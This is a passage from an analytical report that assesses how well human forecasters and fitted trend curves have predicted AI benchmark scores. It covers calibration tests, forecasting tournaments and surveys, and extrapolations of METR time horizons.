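Here $\mu$ sets the typical miss rate, $u_b$ allows some benchmarks to be harder to forecast than others, and $v_t$ allows a whole period to be unusual. Without $v_t$, one surprising year on 30 benchmarks counts as 30 independent pieces of evidence. Including $v_t$ is correct, but three periods are too few to estimate its spread well, so the assumed spread largely determines the answer.

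Adding more benchmarks does not solve this. If errors are correlated at 0.5, 20 simultaneous intervals count as about 4.9 independent ones, and 100 count as only 5.9. Another year of forecasts on the same 20 benchmarks could add more evidence than 80 new benchmarks would. Farmer and Lafond's pooling was better justified because their series ranged from beer to transistors and some ran for decades. Even so, much of their data on chemicals came from one book published in 1972.

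### Tests that allow repeated looks

People testing live forecasts will want to check results as they come in. But an ordinary test produces too many false alarms if they repeat it after every outcome and stop at the first significant result. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) avoids this by using e-values, which work like a series of fair bets against the forecaster.

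A tester who suspects that a forecaster's 90% intervals cover only 70% of outcomes can bet against them, starting with a capital of 1 and multiplying it by 3 (0.3/0.1) after each miss and by about 0.78 (0.7/0.9) after each hit. If the forecaster is calibrated, the capital stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check the capital after every forecast and reject calibration as soon as it reaches 20. Three misses at the start would be enough, since they raise the capital to 27. If the true coverage is 70%, reaching 20 typically takes about 20 forecasts.

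Monitoring calibration continuously can reveal problems that a single check at the end would miss, as it did when Arnold and colleagues tested one-day forecasts of wind gusts at Schwerin in Germany. The PIT histogram for the whole period looked almost flat, but the forecasts had been biased in one direction until the end of 2011 and in the other direction afterwards. By the end of 2011 the e-value had passed ten million, which was overwhelming evidence of miscalibration. It later fell almost to zero because the test still assumed the old bias.

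That test had over 1,800 days of forecasts and used the first year to learn what kind of fault to bet on. In the standard version, the first ten e-values equal 1 while the method learns, so ten outcomes would provide no evidence. With few forecasts, the tester has to choose the bet in advance, as in the example of 70% coverage.

Overlapping forecasts reduce the test's power further. Arnold and colleagues split them into separate sequences, multiply the e-values within each and average the results. Monthly forecasts with a one-year lead time need twelve sequences, each of which gains one outcome a year. If all 24 forecasts from the first two years missed, the capital in the example would be only 9. The threshold is also higher if the tester wants to reject as soon as the capital crosses it. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives this threshold as $e\ln(k)/\alpha$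 for a lead time of $k$ steps and a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, which is 135 for twelve months and 5%. With this bet, the capital would not reach 135 until the fifth year, even if every forecast missed.

### What a handful of outcomes can still show

A count of missed 90% intervals is not conclusive without some assumption about how the errors depend on each other. If the errors were perfectly correlated, all of a calibrated forecaster's intervals would miss together 10% of the time, so even 20 misses out of 20 could be bad luck.

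One very large miss can refute a published distribution, even when forecasts are few and their errors are dependent, once the tester has ruled out a change in the benchmark or a scoring mistake. Suppose a forecaster publishes 20 normal distributions, and one outcome lands five standard deviations from the centre. If that distribution was right, the chance of a miss at least that large was about 1 in 1.7 million. If all 20 were right, the chance of at least one such miss was at most 20 times as large, or about 1 in 87,000, however the errors depend on each other. The miss is much weaker evidence about coverage, because a forecaster can get the 90% interval right and still give far too little probability to extreme results.

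When forecast errors are correlated, errors that all fall on one side are weaker evidence of miscalibration than they look. If five forecasts are independent and calibrated, all five outcomes will exceed their medians about 3% of the time. If the errors are normal and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is one in six. For $n$ forecasts with that correlation, the chance is $1/(n+1)$, so even 20 outcomes out of 20 would exceed their medians almost 5% of the time, compared with about one time in a million under independence. A single unexpected advance would produce a run of results above the median, even if the forecaster had given such advances the right probability.

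Misses can be stronger evidence of miscalibration when they come from different generations of models than when they come from a single release. Suppose three outcomes all land above a forecaster's 90% intervals, and a calibrated forecaster would have a 5% chance of each such miss. If a different generation decided each outcome and the generations are independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss all three this way only once in 8,000 times, so the forecaster has good reason to raise the next forecast. If one release decided all three, the chance could be as high as one in 20.

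## How forecasts made by people have fared

People's median forecasts of benchmark scores have more often been too low than too high. Their intervals have a mixed record, which is easy to misread because some organisers asked for 50% intervals, some for 80% intervals and some for whole distributions. All the forecasts in this section were made before the results were public, so only an insider could have known an outcome. One participant in two of the exercises had known GPT-4's MMLU score for months before it was public, and chose not to forecast it.

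### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, and colleagues started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. The forecasters gave full probability distributions for the record scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU and two vision tests. Adversarial CIFAR-10 uses small pictures altered to fool the system, and Something Something v2 uses short videos of everyday actions. The table shows the first year's results.

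| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual record |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | somewhat lower |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | somewhat higher |

The MATH and MMLU records were far into the upper tails of the forecasts, where the forecasters had put almost no probability. The two vision results were also towards the tails, one on each side, but the forecasters had given those regions some probability. The forecasts were therefore centred too low on three benchmarks and too high on CIFAR-10, and they also look too narrow.

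Forecasters predicted that the record on MATH would be 12.7% when the question resolved on 30 June 2022. That day, Google published Minerva, a model for mathematical problems, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast would have been slightly too high. The forecasters' distribution was still poor, because a large jump was possible on any day of the year and they had almost ruled one out.

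The Hypermind forecasters submitted new forecasts for June 2023 by the middle of August 2022. The MATH record was 69.6%, inside their fairly narrow distribution, but the MMLU record of 86.4% was again far outside it. Steinhardt had published separate forecasts in July 2022, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of the MATH forecast and the 66th percentile of the MMLU forecast. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, gave distributions similar to Steinhardt's at the same time. The Hypermind forecasters did worse even though they had an extra month of information. In July their MMLU median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%.

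The resolution rules also affected the MATH outcome. They excluded a score about ten points above the official record because the model's developers had trained it on prohibited data.

### Opposite biases on Metaculus

Metaculus combines its users' distributions into one forecast. In 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions there about AI progress, with lead times from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. Open Philanthropy calculated the PIT value of each result, using the forecast at the time the question closed. For questions where a lower number meant faster progress, it reversed the scale, so a high PIT value always meant AI had progressed faster than forecasters expected.

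Across all the questions, the analysis found no sign of bias. It used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative share of PIT values and the diagonal that calibrated forecasts would follow. With 69 independent questions, the test rejects calibration only if that gap exceeds about 16 percentage points, so a moderate bias could easily go unnoticed.

The forecasts looked unbiased overall because errors on different subjects cancelled out. They were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. Forecasts for economic indicators were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference. In a regression, benchmarks differed from each of the other groups (all p-values below 0.01).

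The overestimates are weak evidence about AI capabilities. Some of the computing questions were about the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations rather than train AI systems. The number of papers posted in a six-month period may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

The forecast distributions were also too narrow on the low side, giving too little probability to very slow progress. When a result fell below the median forecast, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With calibrated forecasts, four times as many results would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

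The tournament's forecasts were modestly accurate. On Metaculus's version of the logarithmic score, higher is better and a uniform distribution over the allowed range scores zero. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. Open Philanthropy found no relationship between accuracy and lead time. Forecasts were also no more accurate on questions with more forecasters, though every question had at least 25.

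### Four surprises in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have resolved, including four about what AI systems could do. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the outcomes.

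| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these figures are the chances of results at least that good, both groups' medians were too low on all four questions. The number of outcomes inside the intervals depends on the nominal level. A central 90% interval leaves 5% above it, so the superforecasters' 90% intervals would have contained three of the four outcomes. Their 80% intervals, which leave 10% above, would have contained only one. The experts' 90% intervals would have contained all four and their 80% intervals three.

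Fisher's method combines several such probabilities into one. If the four outcomes were independent, it gives a 0.8% chance of results this surprising if the superforecasters were calibrated, and a 13% chance if the experts were. But all four outcomes depended on the progress of language models, so the evidence against the superforecasters is weaker than 0.8% suggests.

At first, the tournament's superforecasters put the 95th percentile of the MATH record for 2024 at only 55%. Minerva's score of 50.3% came out around that time, and many of them had apparently not taken it into account. In a later stage, the AI experts gave a median of 80% for 2024 and a 95th percentile of 95%. Steinhardt's forecast for the same year had nearly the same median, 80.7%, but a 95th percentile of 97.5%. By August 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave a 15% chance that the record would exceed the experts' 95th percentile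 and a 7% chance that it would exceed Steinhardt's. Each forecast was meant to leave a 5% chance of this, so the experts' upper tail looked too thin.

Across all 38 resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group beat two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The baselines did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend baseline.

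### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of that year in a survey by AI Digest. Respondents gave a median and could add an 80% interval. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. Nearly three quarters reported some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

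| Benchmark | Record at the time | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
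| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |

(RE-Bench scores are not percentages. On its scale, 1 is the performance of human experts.)

The median forecasts were almost exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The error on SWE-bench Verified was little more than half the error on OSWorld in percentage points, but the two errors were about equal on the logit scale. The error on Cybench was nearly twice as large as either on that scale.

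The intervals did well. About 557 of the 684 valid ones (81%) contained the result. However, the respondents were all forecasting the same five outcomes, so these are far from 684 independent tests. If Cybench had ended at 62%, coverage would probably have been higher with the same forecasts. Of the people who answered each question, 36% to 39% gave a valid interval, and they may have been more careful than the rest. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, and the coverage figure may still be based on the lower score.

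A more accurate median did not always come with better coverage. The FrontierMath median was off by less than a point, yet almost a quarter of the intervals missed the result, whereas only 13% missed for SWE-bench, where the median was off by seven points. The FrontierMath median was so close partly because it combined two sets of forecasts with opposite errors. Before OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which raised the record from 2% to about 24%, the median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result. After the announcement, it was around 10% above.

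Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Cotra, whose forecast for the end of 2026 appeared earlier as a scoring example, came third overall.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds, with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. For numerical questions, panelists normally give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so the range from the 25th to the 75th is a 50% interval.

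The table shows the FrontierMath forecasts, with the median answer for each percentile.

| | Experts: median | Experts: 25th–75th percentile | Public: median | Public: 25th–75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 23.3–41.3% | 27% | 20–35% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 38–70% | 38% | 28–50% |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 51.6–93% | 50% | 36–65% |

The 2025 result of 40.7% was just inside the experts' range and above the public's. It also exceeded more than three quarters of the experts' individual medians. Murphy and colleagues warn against reading a range built from separate medians as an ordinary interval, since it may not match any single expert's interval. About half a year earlier, respondents to AI Digest's survey had forecast 40% for the same date. The comparison favours the survey respondents, but it rests on one outcome.

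Two later rounds of LEAP produced median forecasts that looked too low within weeks. In November and December 2025, experts forecast the record on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives their median as 14% for 2026, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. According to a reader's comment on the post, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. No earlier model had solved more than one, but four of them together had solved three different problems. A forecast of the model's underlying ability would therefore have missed by less than the scores suggest.

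In April and May 2026, the panel forecast what the record for METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey started. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos, which already exceeded the public's median with more than seven months of the year left.

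### Three hits in five for one panellist

In a personal review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the panellist Todd (2026) counts three of five outcomes inside the forecast intervals and two far above them. If the intervals run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as LEAP's usually do, they should contain about half the outcomes, so three in five does not suggest overconfidence.

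The count is also provisional, because only one of the three hits is settled. That forecast was for the share of work tasks done with AI assistance, which was 5.7% at the end of 2025. The other two are for AI companies' revenue and METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. Todd forecast a time horizon of 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9. METR has since changed its tasks, so the result may depend on which set of tasks is used.

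The two misses are on LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath. Todd forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026 and reports that the record had reached 53% by the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, Todd compares a forecast of 32% "by the end of 2026" with a record of 94% that September, a gap of 62 points. But the LEAP question asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so the 32% was probably for the end of 2025. In that case the median forecast was only about nine points too low, though the result may still have been outside Todd's interval.

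The 94% also can't be a score on the version of FrontierMath that the panel was forecasting. Because 43% of that version's problems are faulty, a system that did all the mathematics correctly would score about 57%. Under LEAP's rules, if the problems change, the institute will try to have models tested on the original set. A system that solves 94% of the sound problems and gets no credit for the faulty ones would score about 54% on that set. That is almost exactly the experts' median for the end of 2027, reached more than a year early. Counting only the sound problems also raises the 2025 record from 40.7% to about 71%, so models have improved since then, but by less than a jump from 40% to 94% suggests.

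Some forecasts of dates appear much less accurate. In a survey from December 2024 that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that a mathematics institute selected in 2000. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. LEAP's experts had given a median probability of 20% that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2030, and Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027. One event that a forecaster considered 20% likely is weak evidence of poor calibration. If the solution holds up, it is stronger evidence against the researchers' median, which would be about 28 years too late.

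### When forecasters expected too much

Several groups have overestimated progress on individual benchmarks. The Hypermind forecasters were too high on adversarial CIFAR-10, and AI Digest's respondents were too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some of those respondents expected rapid gains because AI companies were training their models specifically for coding problems like these. Others noted that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores start to climb. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly sound and can't fully explain why the forecasts were too high. Faulty questions probably affect only 5–10% of the benchmark, and the models Epoch AI had tested collectively solved 87% of the problems.

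The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the survey made a larger error on FrontierMath. In May 2025, the researcher expected the record to end the year clearly above 50% and thought a forecast of 75% was also reasonable. About three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, and models seemed likely to solve most of those. The record at the end of the year was 40.7%. The researcher later concluded that these levels are a poor guide to how difficult problems are for AI systems. The faulty problems that Epoch AI discovered afterwards are another explanation, because even a model that did all the mathematics correctly could not have scored 75%.

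AI company leaders have also tended to be slightly too optimistic. In Todd's assessment, the progress they predicted for the next six months typically took six to 18 months. Forecasters have been too optimistic about other technologies as well. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast for the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. The low forecasts for AI benchmarks therefore don't come from a general reluctance to predict technical progress.

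### Why the forecasts missed

Limits in the forecasting software explain little of the error. Hypermind capped the width of a distribution, and the forecaster Eli Lifland complained about this when forecasting MMLU. He later estimated a 40% chance that the 2022 result would have been inside his 90% interval without the cap. But his MATH forecast had not reached the cap, and he thought the record would very probably have been above his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt also paid a group called Samotsvety for a MATH forecast, which they made with software that had no cap. They put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile for 2026, so they too must have considered that score very unlikely for 2022.

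Outdated starting points matter more. The clearest case is a question in AI Digest's survey about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Applying the median forecast's growth factor to the correct starting figure would have given $21.8 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated figure accounts for almost half of the miss.

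The effect is less consistent for benchmarks. Some respondents started from a SWE-bench Verified record of 55% when it was already 71.7%, yet the overall median forecast was still too high. On FrontierMath, the starting figure of 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, but Epoch AI's tests decided the outcome, and the same model's highest score on those was 18.7%. The published starting point was therefore about five points too high for the question.

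Todd attributes the errors mainly to an expectation that progress would return to its earlier pace. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, and many of Todd's forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one. On Epoch AI's capability index, the old trend was about 8.2 points a year and the new one about 15.5. If the faster trend continues, a forecast halfway between them is 3.7 points too low after one year, or roughly three months of progress at the faster rate. Over several years the shortfall becomes large.

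LEAP's forecasts of the 80% time horizon fit this explanation well. A rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's original trend since 2019 for the 50% time horizon. At the faster rate that METR had measured since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, the 80% horizon would reach about 5.8 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6. Giving some weight to the slower trend was reasonable, but the interval then had to be wide enough to include both trends.

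Another of Todd's explanations is that forecasters think linearly when scores are low. Rises from 2% to 4% and from 10% to 20% are both doublings, and they are similar in size on the logit scale, at 0.7 and 0.8. But a forecaster who thinks in percentage points might see a score rise from 2% to 4% and expect a later rise from 10% to about 12%, which is only 0.2 on the logit scale.

This can't explain the worst miss, though. The 2022 forecast for MATH was a rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, a step of about 0.7 on the logit scale. The actual step was 2.6, so extending the trend on that scale would not have been enough unless the trend had already been very steep. A similar jump had happened on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, where the record went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's introduction. A forecaster who knew this could have kept a low median for MATH, since most new benchmarks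 might not move so fast, and still put the upper end of a 90% interval above 50%.

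## How fitted curves have fared

Curves fitted to public data have a shorter track record than human forecasters. Most published extrapolations extend years ahead or give a single number without an interval. The best test so far comes from Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who compared six ways of extending benchmark trends on past data. In February 2025 they used one of the six to forecast scores on three benchmarks for January 2026, and the dates, with 95% intervals, when models would reach a high score on each. Enough results are now available to check both the scores and the dates.

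### Six methods

Each method starts from one of two inputs, a model's release date or its training compute. The two simplest methods fit an S-curve straight from the input $x$ to the benchmark score $y$:

$$y=\sigma(ax+b)$$

The other four take two steps. They fit a straight line from the input to a general measure of capability $z$, then an S-curve from that measure to the score:

$$z=cx+d,\qquad y=\sigma(ez+f)$$

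One choice of $z$ is a model's Chatbot Arena rating (Elo). The other is the first principal component of several benchmark scores, a weighted combination that earlier research found accounts for about 80% of the variation between models.

The second step makes better use of scarce data. Few models hold a record, so a curve fitted directly to records has only a handful of data points. The S-curve from capability to score can be fitted to every model, as long as weak and strong models follow the same curve. Only the straight line has to be fitted to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model (or, for trends in compute, no model using less compute) outscores.

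Compute needs an adjustment first, because developers often train small models on far more text than is efficient, to make them cheap to run. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Llama 3 8B took about $7.2\times10^{23}$ operations to train and Qwen1.5-32B about $5.8\times10^{23}$. Yet the Qwen model scored higher on five of the six benchmarks in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues therefore estimate each model's training loss (its error in predicting text) from its number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

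$$\hat L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

They then replace the model's actual compute with the smallest amount, $6ND$, that would reach the same loss.

This adjustment comes from David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen found that compute predicts average performance across the many tasks in BIG-Bench, but not performance on individual tasks. Some of the errors on single tasks cancel in an average. A forecast for a benchmark with few tasks should therefore have a wider interval. Two of the three benchmarks that Pimpale and colleagues forecast are small, with 40 tasks in Cybench and seven in RE-Bench.

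### The backtest on 38 models

For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard by release date into four groups of roughly equal size. They used an expanding window with three forecast origins, fitting each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth. They counted errors only for frontier models. The table gives the root-mean-square error, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

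| | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the score | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method used release date to predict the principal component, then used that to predict the benchmark score. The Elo version was nearly as accurate. A typical miss of eight or nine points does not show whether 95% intervals would have contained 95% of the outcomes, and the backtest did not check any intervals.

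The errors are also weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that some of the test periods lasted only two months. All 38 models in the backtest had downloadable weights, so its "frontier" excluded every GPT, Claude and Gemini model, although the live forecasts were mostly about such models.

The earlier fits also apparently used Elo ratings that included later votes, rather than the ratings available at the time, because the published table has only one rating per model. Some scores look wrong. Qwen2.5-72B has 1% on the leaderboard's hard mathematics problems, while its predecessor Qwen2-72B has 38%. This is more likely a scoring fault than a collapse in ability, and the two-step methods fitted their S-curve to all models, including ones like this.

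### Whether dates beat compute

Pimpale and colleagues conclude that release date predicts better than compute overall, but their table supports this only for the two-step methods. Compute did slightly better in the direct fits, and the largest gap in favour of release date comes from the one method that combined compute with Elo, which did badly.

The two sets of methods were also tested on partly different points, because a model can be on the frontier by date without being on it by compute. With so few points, a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. But the backtest helped the compute methods by supplying the actual compute of each future model, whereas someone forecasting next year's record from compute must first forecast how much compute developers will use.

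Models in the backtest show why forecasts based on either compute or release date can fail. Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, took about twice as much compute as Gemma 2 9B, from June 2024, but scored 24% on MMLU-Pro, compared with Gemma's 39%. Training methods had improved in between, and release dates reflect that improvement while compute figures don't. Release dates fail when a forecaster has to predict the scores of all models instead of only the best. Llama 3.2 1B came out two months after Llama 3.1 70B but scored 17% on MMLU-Pro, compared with the older model's 53%. In a separate backtest on all models, which fitted only the S-curve to the score, forecasts had an error of 0.146 using release date and 0.102 using compute.

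Compute predicts time horizons well when training methods stay the same. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in scale. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, over about four orders of magnitude. Extrapolating a trend by date means assuming that compute will keep growing at its past rate. If that growth slowed, the extrapolation would probably overestimate progress, and forecasters could use a compute-based curve to estimate by how much.

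Nobody can yet settle the question for leading systems. Costa's audit found few systems with both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, and no compute estimates for the closed 2026 systems it selected. For now, the better argument for using dates is that they are publicly known.

### The forecasts for January 2026

For the live forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose the method that predicts Elo from release date and then benchmark performance from Elo. It had come second in the backtest, but they used it because nearly every leading model had an Elo rating, while many lacked the scores needed to calculate the principal component.

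They made two kinds of forecast because scores depend heavily on the scaffold. The low forecast assumed their own simple scaffold, with a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The high forecast used the best publicly reported results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. The low forecasts were 54% for SWE-bench Verified and 55% for Cybench. Public records don't show whether these low forecasts were right, since a tester would have to run the models of late 2025 in the same simple scaffold.

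The table compares the other forecasts with the results that Epoch AI used to resolve the AI Digest survey. RE-Bench had no high forecast because there were no public results from optimised scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Result at the end of 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Cybench | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

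(One passage of the paper gives 85% for SWE-bench Verified, which would reduce the error to four points.)

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they fitted the curves mostly to models that came before reasoning models. Their forecasts were too low on two of the three benchmarks but too high on the third, SWE-bench Verified. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that the group's scenario was also too high on that benchmark. The group had predicted a top score of 85% by mid-2025, when the actual best was 74.5%.

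The curve was slightly closer than the survey's median on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and much further off on RE-Bench. Assuming no change would have been worse than using the curve on all three. For SWE-bench Verified, the no-change baseline should be about 62%, not the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for o3. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) that the higher figure took the best of five attempts, while their survey accepted only single attempts. With the 62% baseline, the curve's error is about a third of the no-change error. On RE-Bench, where the record had been 0.61, the curve's error is about three quarters of the no-change error.

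The Cybench forecast may have missed partly because its starting data were poor. In the simple scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 20% of the tasks, but Binksmith and colleagues cite 35% for the same model from another test. They later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Pimpale and colleagues' high and low forecasts for Cybench were only 11 points apart, compared with 33 for SWE-bench Verified, a difference they noted themselves. They suspected that developers had not yet put much effort into scaffolds for Cybench. If so, some of the later rise came from better scaffolds, which a curve based on Elo could not predict.

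The RE-Bench result needs more care because the test conditions changed. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 covers five of the seven tasks. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that Google left out the other two because they require internet access. The model had 16 two-hour attempts at each of the five, and Google took the best attempt on all but one task. Pimpale and colleagues based their forecast on METR's scores for eight earlier models and did not know exactly which scaffold METR had used.

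The forecast would have been too low even with the missing tasks included. If Gemini 3 Pro had scored zero on both, the score of the unimproved starting code, its average over all seven would have been about 0.81, still above 0.73. The 16 attempts might account for some of the gap. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.51 in METR's data, while the survey reported 0.61 for its best of 128 half-hour attempts.

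### Three dates with 95% intervals

Pimpale and colleagues used a bootstrap with 10,000 resamples to estimate when the fitted curves would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and 1.0 on RE-Bench, the score of a human expert's reference solution. The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench use the high forecasts. These dates make it possible to test the forecast intervals.

| Threshold | Central forecast | 95% interval | First known result |
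|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 – September 2027 | April 2026 |
| Cybench, 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 – April 2029 | February 2026 |
| RE-Bench, 1.0 | December 2026 | August 2025 – May 2033 | November 2025 |

Two outcomes fall inside their intervals and one falls before its interval begins.

The forecast date for SWE-bench Verified was only a month off, although progress did not follow the curve. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February 2026, no better than the record at the end of 2025. Then Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% on 7 April, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*. The commenter had not been sure that a benchmark with faulty questions allowed a score that high. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to that model, so a rule that counted only publicly available systems might give a later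 date. The forecast would still be a hit if that date fell before October 2027.

How well a fitted curve predicted Cybench scores depends on tasks that nobody ran. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's tests, gives an average success rate of 93% on 37 of the 40 tasks. If the model had failed the other three, its score on the full set would have been 86%. Two months later, in the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that its grading had marked some correct answers as wrong. *Cybench*, a page of notes on that card, gives new scores of 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a subset of 35 tasks.

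If every missing task counts as a failure, such runs can never reach the threshold, because 35 successes out of 40 make only 87.5%. That rule seems too strict for a model that solved everything it tried. It is more natural to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90% in February, about two months before the interval began. The new scores also suggest that the record at the end of 2025 was closer to 89% than 82%, in which case the January forecast of 66% was 23 points too low.

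The RE-Bench hit is fairly safe. To average 1.0 over all seven tasks, Gemini 3 Pro would have needed an average of 0.68 on the two that Google omitted. If it fell short, a later system would have crossed the threshold instead, and the forecast interval runs until 2033. An earlier, unmeasured crossing is also possible, but it would turn the hit into a miss only if it happened before August 2025. Later pass-or-fail figures do not help date the crossing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists success rates of 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 in METR's runs, but the forecast was about average scores.

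One miss in three is weak evidence that the 95% intervals are miscalibrated. A calibrated forecaster would miss at least one of three independent outcomes 14% of the time, and these outcomes are not independent. The intervals also differ greatly in width. The RE-Bench interval covers nearly eight years, so it could hardly miss, but it is too wide to plan around. Its penalty under the interval score described earlier, measured in months, is 93, compared with 23 for SWE-bench Verified. The Cybench interval is 36 months wide and missed by about two months, so its penalty is roughly 116, only a little more than RE-Bench's.

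### METR's seven-month doubling

The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 59 minutes and extends the trend that Kwa and colleagues published in March 2025. It uses their central doubling time of 212 days and the shortest one in their 95% confidence interval, 171 days. The measured values are from METR's first task suite, except the last, which is from version 1.1.

| System | Release | At 212 days | At 171 days | Measured |
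|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 70 min | 73 min | 94 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 101 min | 115 min | 138 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 144 min | 178 min | 289 min |
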